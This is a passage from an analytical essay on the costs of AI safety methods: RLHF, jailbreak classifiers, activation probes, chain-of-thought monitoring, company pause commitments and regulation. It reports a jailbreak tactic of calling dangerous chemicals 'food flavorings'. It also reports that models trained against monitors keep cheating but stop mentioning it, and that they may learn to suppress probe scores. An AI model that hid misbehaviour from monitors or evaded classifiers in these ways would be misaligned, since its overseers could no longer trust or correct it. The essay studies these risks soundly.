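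In several cases, the wait was shorter because users were willing to pay. NASA paid for better decoders when a decoder still filled a rack, and makers of telephone modems later did the same because a faster modem was worth more. Yet matrix multiplication has some of the richest users in the world, and the theorists' methods are still impractical. Those theorists competed to lower the exponent, which was often easiest if they let the fixed factor grow. Algebraic coding theorists similarly tried to maximise the difference between valid messages, but turbo codes came close to the Shannon limit despite scoring rather poorly on that measure.

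Both sides of the alignment dispute can therefore cite Gallager's work. Nobody could afford his decoder for decades, and according to a National Academies Press article, he said he would have failed in a research climate focused on inventions and start-up companies. But he and Elias were looking for codes that a receiver could decode with a feasible amount of work. They insisted from the start that the work grow slowly and left the price of the first machine for later. This resembles Christiano's demand that overhead should shrink as systems grow. Researchers on fast matrix multiplication also wanted the work to grow slowly, but they never had a version that was useful at realistic sizes and that engineers could improve.

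### Why these examples are a biased sample

People remember Gallager's codes because they succeeded, but Costello and Forney also mention methods that did not. Sequential decoding served the first coded space mission, in 1968, but by the time electronics could support it properly, Viterbi's method was more attractive. Codes based on algebraic geometry beat a famous theoretical bound around 1980, yet nobody had adopted them for practical use by 2006. A supporter of either could have argued that engineers would cut the cost later. If 100 theoretical methods appear and five become cheap, textbooks will mostly describe those five, and their readers will overestimate the success rate.

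Experts in a field cannot easily correct for this. In a 1971 workshop talk remembered as "coding is dead", a leading coding theorist described his colleagues as cut off from reality, yet modern communications depend on their subject. The dates are also easy to choose selectively. Error correction took 45 years counting from Shannon, but Viterbi's method took about eight.

The comparison with alignment has a more serious weakness, because the incentives and the difficulty of the problem differ. A phone company that skipped error correction would have sold worse phones, so good codes had a negative tax in the terms of the first section, whereas a company that skips an AI safety method may gain customers. Engineers also kept using the codes they had while they waited for better ones, and the problem didn't get harder in the meantime because the Shannon limit for a given channel is fixed. A safety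 method has to keep up with AI systems that become more capable every few months.

Encrypted computing is the closest match to alignment, because it competes with a cheaper product that leaves out the protection. The Stack reports that long delays have put off business customers. *Niobium opens developer partner programme for The Fog* (Salivio, 2026) describes a cloud service for encrypted computing that was only beginning to admit outside developers seventeen years after Gentry's proof. Nearly all cloud companies still process customers' data unencrypted.

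## Which safety methods have AI companies adopted, and what did they cost?

Encrypted computing loses customers to cheaper services that lack its protection. The safety methods that AI companies use every day have mostly avoided this problem. The most widespread one, RLHF, took little computing and gave customers a product they preferred, so its success does not show which of these mattered more. Other cases give clearer evidence.

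### How RLHF spread

Researchers first used RLHF in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike were co-authors. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more requests for stories.

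OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. The contractors wrote good answers to various requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. From these rankings, the researchers trained a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the one scoring *a* is

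1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer it, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored these answers in place of the contractors, so nobody had to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

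For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and the reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day.) Together they added 1.8% to the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which needs over a hundred times as much computing to run. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models.

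The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during the reinforcement learning. It then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still lagged on translation and reading. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model was simpler, but never fully restored the scores. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to eliminate the loss for the reason Christiano had given in 2017, that worse performance from aligned models encourages people to use more capable models that nobody has aligned.

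In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost, including researchers and contractors, was 5–20% of GPT-3's, roughly 3 to 11 times the share for computing alone. OpenAI later cut the time needed to align a model from nine months to about three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to continue, because people cannot reliably rank answers to questions that are too hard for them, and more capable models would need new techniques.

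InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways. When it had to answer from a given text, it made things up about half as often. It also wrote less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic text when asked to be offensive. The training had mainly taught it to follow instructions, which customers would pay for but which did nothing to stop a customer with bad intentions.

### What came after RLHF

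Later methods removed some of RLHF's expensive parts. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several that do without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, keeps RLHF's formula for the chance that a person prefers one answer to another, but scores each answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, only needs each answer to be labeled desirable or undesirable, so nobody has to compare answers in pairs.

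Anthropic has also used Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training. Companies now add reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming problems, where a program can check many of the answers and reward the model without human judgement. Companies do not publish full training details for their frontier models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2022 procedure survives. The newer methods also make models both more useful and better behaved, which is what made the 2022 procedure popular.

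### Classifiers against misuse

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets around a model's training to refuse it. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because someone without expertise could use one to get a model's help with every step of making a chemical or biological weapon.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two smaller models to guard the main one. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. To train them, the researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects and had a language model write examples of both. They then disguised the examples by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

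Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense against jailbreaks. The researchers' goals included low overhead, fast replies and few wrongful refusals, but they built the first prototype mainly to be hard to break. The post reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking the prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical.

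The team then trained a version that needed less computing. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computing needed for an answer and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase came from 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. In a public contest that February, four participants got past the classifiers and obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

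Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while they were still expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a much cheaper system, which grew out of an attempt to fix a weakness in the earlier classifiers. Attackers had learned to have Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. The researchers first switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run than the system it replaced.

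They saved that computation by checking conversations in two stages. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of conversations to a larger one. Because a false alarm from the small classifier led to a second check instead of a refusal, it could flag conversations more readily. Newer classifier models and more efficient code also contributed much of the saving. In the final design, a linear probe did the screening instead. The probe multiplies a model's internal activity by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The model already calculates this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

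A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The two make different mistakes, so combining their scores catches more jailbreaks than using either alone.

| System | Computing, compared with the earlier classifiers | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
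|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's computing overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4. If computing were the only expense, guarding a billion answers that cost one cent each would add about $100,000 instead of $2.4 million.

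The size of some headline improvements depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to the exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the earlier classifiers. Anthropic's post reports 87% fewer refusals, from a 2025 baseline of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the rate of 0.073% that the table lists for the earlier classifiers. The last jailbreak figure comes from a single success in 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be as high as that of the two systems above it. The reduction in computation is much better established than the final gain in security.

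This case supports solving a problem first and cutting the cost later. Anthropic started with a prototype too expensive to sell, had a usable version by February 2025, and reduced its overhead to about 1% within another year. But the overhead was a constant factor, which ordinary engineering can reduce. The team also had a cost target from the beginning, which the first prototype missed.

### Detectors inside Gemini

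Google DeepMind reached a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team had turned to simpler methods, was a co-author. The paper estimated that having an equally capable model check every request could double the cost of the service. The best probes made about as few errors as a Gemini model doing the same check, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

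Long documents were difficult for basic probes, which average their scores over all the text. Ten suspicious words count for a tenth of the average in a 100-word request but only a thousandth in a 10,000-word one. Training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring part of the text, however much harmless material surrounds it.

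Kramár and colleagues combined probes with a language model, which checked the cases the probes were uncertain about. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google used the findings to put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about subjects such as biology for closer checking. These methods don't make the models secure, and Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did little against attackers who kept adapting to the detector.

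### Why these methods target misuse

These detectors all look for users who want something harmful, and outsiders can easily check whether they work. A journalist can publish a chatbot's instructions for making nerve gas, and a regulator can hire people to try to get such instructions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, though protection still varied across companies.

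Misalignment is harder to demonstrate than a jailbreak. If a model does worse work than it could, a customer may never notice, and a rival cannot easily advertise that its own model is free of the problem. Detectors for misalignment also need examples to learn from. Contest participants produce thousands of real jailbreaks, but nobody has a comparable collection of models scheming without being prompted to.

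Sharma and colleagues suggested that developers could extend their classifiers to misaligned behaviour by rewriting the list of forbidden content. It is unclear whether this would work against a model that tried to avoid detection. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a November study of probes, covers only misuse by users and leaves that question open. It describes the question as especially pressing if developers use the probe's scores in training, since a model might then learn to keep the scores low while behaving as before.

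### Reading a model's reasoning

The main check that companies use against misalignment added almost no cost, because it relies on reasoning that models already write out. Since late 2024, developers have trained leading models to produce this reasoning, or chain of thought, because it helps the models solve harder problems. A second model can check the text for misbehaviour. In tests of its own and other companies' models, OpenAI found that reading the reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than looking at actions and answers alone. When a conversation looked suspicious, researchers could ask the model follow-up questions and read its new reasoning, so they paid for this extra check only in those cases.

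In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several companies and institutes warned that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes the method's existence to "good fortune rather than inevitability". Readable reasoning is a by-product of one way of making models more capable, and companies could lose it by adopting another.

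Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that punishing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating at first makes it both more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the model continues to cheat but stops mentioning it. To keep the reasoning informative, developers may have to leave it out of the reward, giving up the early improvement and accepting a less obedient model in the short term.

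In the other meaning, described in the first section, a developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. Suppose the smaller model costs half as much per word but needs three times as many words. The developer pays 50% more for a similar answer, and customers may wait longer. OpenAI wrote that paying this tax might become necessary as models took on riskier work.

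Even the first kind of tax, which takes little computing power, requires discipline. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let some models' reasoning influence their rewards. It investigated and judged that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found most, but not all, of OpenAI's evidence reassuring.

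In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still optimistic. But by September, OpenAI's tests showed that its new model, Astra, revealed less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning than earlier models had. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

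In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue as models grow. Better initial training lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, and later training can give it more control over what it writes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, with some changes happening faster than they had expected.

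Reading the text will stay cheap, but the text is becoming less informative, and the known ways to prevent this may make the model weaker or more expensive. In April 2026, OpenAI made the problem easier to follow by releasing its tests for other developers and adding the results to its published reports on earlier models. But it later released Astra despite the lower scores, which suggests it did not consider the loss serious enough to hold back a more capable product.

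### Low cost or a better product?

Low cost alone explains little of this adoption. Anthropic used its classifiers before it had the version with 1% overhead, even though they did nothing to improve the answers ordinary customers got. Leike had warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because paying customers can easily switch suppliers. Anthropic still accepted an overhead of that order.

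The classifiers make the product slightly worse, because they occasionally refuse harmless requests, but they let Anthropic release a new model without breaking its own public commitment. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, it could release a model that might help people make weapons of mass destruction only with adequate safeguards. Kramár and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the need for such safeguards. Without the classifiers, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or break the commitment. An overhead of about a quarter may have looked small compared with the revenue from a new model.

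RLHF and the classifiers both helped their developers sell models. RLHF made people want the models, and the classifiers made releasing them acceptable. Written reasoning also helped sell models, since companies adopted it to make them more capable and only later used it for safety. Debate has not yet made a model more appealing or its release more acceptable, and no company is known to use it for its frontier models.

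Once a company has a reason to want a safety method, the method's drawbacks seem to have more influence on how widely the company uses it. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the first classifiers' overhead and refusals had limited their practical use. A guard that adds 24% overhead may be worth having on one especially dangerous model, whereas one that adds 1% can run on nearly everything. Lower overhead also helps a method survive a change in the company's priorities, since dropping it would save little.

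These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, mostly described by the companies themselves. Companies rarely publish accounts of methods they tried and abandoned, so expensive failures may be missing from the record.

### Cheap methods that companies did not adopt

Low cost does not guarantee that companies will adopt a safety method. Image generators are an early example. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions on what it would draw, which also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more popular. Filters of this kind take little computing compared with generating an image, but the competitors had a commercial reason to do without them. Leike, who gives this example, notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in popularity.

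In 2026, OpenAI may have passed over probes, detectors that look inside a model, which were cheap to run but not yet good enough to trust. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises OpenAI for relying on the model's written reasoning without also using methods that examine its internal workings, though it acknowledges that OpenAI was increasing its investment in alternatives. Anthropic and Google had shown by January that probes add almost nothing to the cost of an answer. But their probes detect misuse, and no one has shown that a similar probe would reliably catch a model that deceives its developers.

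Companies could let customers read a model's full reasoning and run their own checks on it. This takes hardly any extra computing, because the model has already written the text. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what companies offered in May, found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries. Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out unless a customer asked for it, and a summary was one of the options. Full reasoning could help rivals train competing models, so a company may lose more money by sharing it than by running a safeguard that needs much more computing.

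## Will companies pay for safety in delay and computing power?

Anthropic's first classifiers added about a quarter to the computing power needed for each answer, and its engineers soon eliminated most of that increase. Other safety work is harder to make efficient. Research on controlling more capable models takes time and uses computing power that a company could have used for its products. Companies have promised to accept such delays and to set aside computing power for safety, and some of those promises are old enough to compare with what the companies did.

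### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution to this problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike's resignation by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it, but he did not mention the 20%. A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the promised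 computing power.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of everything it would later buy. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, so the team was due 20. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 1.3% of the total. OpenAI also published no schedule, so it could have delivered most of the computing in the fourth year, and until then nobody outside the company could have shown that it was behind.

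### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A pause would last as long as the safeguards took to build, so the possible delay had no upper limit.

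On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training or delay releases when a model's abilities outran its safety measures. Firstpost reports that the company said it would "no longer abide by" the promise and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's main argument for the change, which was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Christiano had made almost the same argument in 2017, but to persuade researchers to look for alignment methods that add little delay or computing power.

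Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for having outsiders review them. These mostly take staff time and require giving up some secrecy. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses instead of tying the company "to the mast". This refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not act on a temptation he expected to feel later. A commitment to pause was useful in the same way, because it still applied when the company had a lot to lose by pausing.

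Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic could answer that it had announced the change openly and that the industry consensus on risks it had hoped for in 2023 never formed. But a company that can rewrite its own policy can drop any commitment in it. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

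### The steps of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect the finished weights from theft.
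- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up.
- It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to projects such as alignment.

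Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to all of Anthropic's existing models.

The 14-day wait targets a feedback loop. Anthropic's models now help its researchers write code and run experiments, so each better model speeds up work on the next. Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to let this loop run without human involvement. A waiting period delays each new model's use in this research and gives people time to examine the model first.

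### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the steps into its model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over the research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the postponed run can use any discoveries made in that time.

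*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Step | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
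| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the first two columns) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's estimates and the third is Gould and Bostock's. All of them assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The total delay can exceed a single wait because developers hold back each new model in turn. It stays fairly small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right.

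Amodei's own goal is much larger. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. On these estimates, even the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days, which concerns when AI becomes dangerous, not when Anthropic can start training its next product. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress towards more powerful AI, the company gives up little in the long race that worries its critics.

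### Serious cost or good publicity?

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50, though he thinks the driver should stop the car.

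Other doubts concerned Anthropic's motives. A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to move its computing to later stages of training anyway, in which case Anthropic would give up almost nothing by delaying. Another reader replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that a slowdown might be sincere and still suit the leading companies, by giving them time to deal with imbalances that fast-improving models had created.

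A third reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic. He pointed out that the company was also moving researchers and improving its security, both of which were costly. He also thought Anthropic could rationally ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance to 60%.

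We can extend his argument to delays of different lengths. In this table, only the 80% and 60% in the first row are his, and the other numbers are invented.

| Anthropic's choice | Chance it finishes first | Chance of a good outcome if it does | Chance if a rival does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Short delay, alone | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Long delay, alone | 10% | 95% | 60% | 64% |
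| Long delay, required of everyone | 50% | 95% | 75% | 85% |

A short delay is worthwhile for Anthropic even if no rival copies it, because the added safety outweighs the ground lost to rivals. A long delay would also make Anthropic's own AI safer, but if no rival copied it, the company would lose too much ground for it to be worthwhile. Consistent with this, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay but dropped an open-ended commitment to pause.

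The argument depends on Anthropic being right that its rivals are more dangerous, and every company in a race has an incentive to believe that it is more careful than the others. If a rival also had an 80% chance of a good outcome, a long delay by Anthropic alone would raise the overall chance from 80% to about 82%. Anthropic would also need a lead to use for safety, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects its lead to be shorter than a month.

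### What changes when everyone has to pay

In the last row of the table, Anthropic keeps its 50% chance of finishing first because its rivals wait too. The same applies to customers. A company that holds back its new model for 60 days while its rivals don't will lose some customers to a competitor with a better one. If every company has to wait, none can gain customers by releasing early, and the remaining drawback is that everyone gets better models later. In the race model described earlier, the teams settled for less safety than they all wanted because they had no way to bind one another.

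Many of the people who would bear these burdens want such a rule. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The companies also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

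Amodei's proposed legislation has five parts, which would impose different costs.

| Proposed rule | Main cost to each developer |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internally using a new frontier model | Staff time, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders | Fees and time before release |
| Independent evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's | Some loss of secrecy |
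| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve its successors | Slower research |
| Government power to block training or release when safety has not kept up with capability | Delay with no fixed limit |

The last rule would restore something like Anthropic's old promise to pause, except that a government would decide when it applied and it would cover every developer. Lifland supports the first three rules and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. He would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research rather than judge each model's safety. He expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough to be hard to avoid, because the science of assessing such risks is immature.

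A common rule removes the disadvantage only among companies that must obey it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the milestones in the earlier table by two to five months, which could use up most of a six-month lead. Amodei thinks that limits on chip exports can protect the lead and that companies can take reasonable precautions without losing it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so he would pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement.

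A rule can also take a larger share of revenue from some companies than from others. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Existing laws reduce this problem by exempting small developers.

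### What the state laws require

Three American states have already imposed some requirements on every large developer. The trade publication The Paypers describes two of the laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

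Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first to require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mainly burden companies with staff time, auditors' fees and publicity about failures. They do not require companies to set aside computing power for alignment or wait before using a new model. The fines would also be too small to enforce an expensive duty. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while six weeks' revenue is about $58 million. A duty to publish a safety framework does not specify what the framework must promise. Anthropic had a published framework both before and after it removed the commitment to pause.

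Voluntary commitments did help produce these laws. GovAI's commentary describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the European Union's AI Act. This is part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical, and then others adopt it or governments require it. So far, the precautions that have spread this way have required fairly little delay or computing power.

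The companies also influence how strict the laws will be. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had written leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both.

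Congress may now be more willing to act. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders have supported AI legislation. The White House may still resist.

### Who has paid, and how much

Anthropic has made the largest voluntary sacrifices for safety on public record. For one model, it accepted using about a quarter more computing power per answer. It has since given up six weeks of pretraining, two weeks of research use of each new frontier model, and the work that more than 100 people would have done to make its models more capable. Even if each of those people cost $2 million a year, the total would be about $200 million, or 0.25% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November. Losing their work on new models probably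 matters more to the company than their pay.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company had joined the stock market 11 days earlier and its shares had dipped below their original price the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But it suggests that shareholders are not frightened by a delay of a few weeks and may even value a reputation for caution.

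Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice. RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI lost about as much time as Anthropic that autumn because of safety problems. If so, OpenAI had a similar delay without choosing it.

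No company is known to have given a fifth of its computing to alignment, or to have stopped training for months while its rivals continued. The two promises that might have required that much computing or delay ended when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety method that doubles the computing needed for each answer, or takes a year longer to apply than a rival's, would therefore have to be required by law, and no law yet requires developers to accept either.

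## Could AI systems do the work of making safe methods cheap?

A safety method that makes an AI product ten times as expensive to run is unlikely to spread unless the law requires it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike pointed out that an AI used for alignment research might be an exception, because it doesn't have to compete for customers and everyone benefits from its discoveries. He thought it might be worth running even if making it safe added 10 or 100 times its original cost. If so, developers could use a safe but very expensive AI to look for much cheaper safe methods.

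### When a very high tax is affordable

Suppose each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and an untaxed AI could do it for 1% of what the new system costs to develop. In Leike's example, a 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost. If the new system costs $1 billion to develop, the alignment work costs $110 million instead of $10 million.

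The same increase would raise the software company's cost for a billion one-cent answers, the example in the first section, from $10 million to $110 million. But selling answers is the company's whole business, while alignment research is a small part of a $1 billion project. A tax of 10,000% would be harder to accept even for research, because alignment work would then cost 101% of the development cost and roughly double the price of the project.

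The example also depends on the tax staying about the same. Each generation does the alignment research for the next, so its own tax adds to the cost of that research. If that cost tripled relative to the cost of development with each generation, it would rise from 11% to 33%, then 99%, then 297%.

Leike also considered a single search for a method that would work on AI of any capability. Its success would depend on whether people could raise enough money in time. If they could raise $10 billion, they could afford research that would cost $100 million without the tax and $1.1 billion with it, so a lower tax would only save money. But they couldn't afford research that would cost $2 billion without the tax and $22 billion with it, so a lower tax could determine whether anyone found the method.

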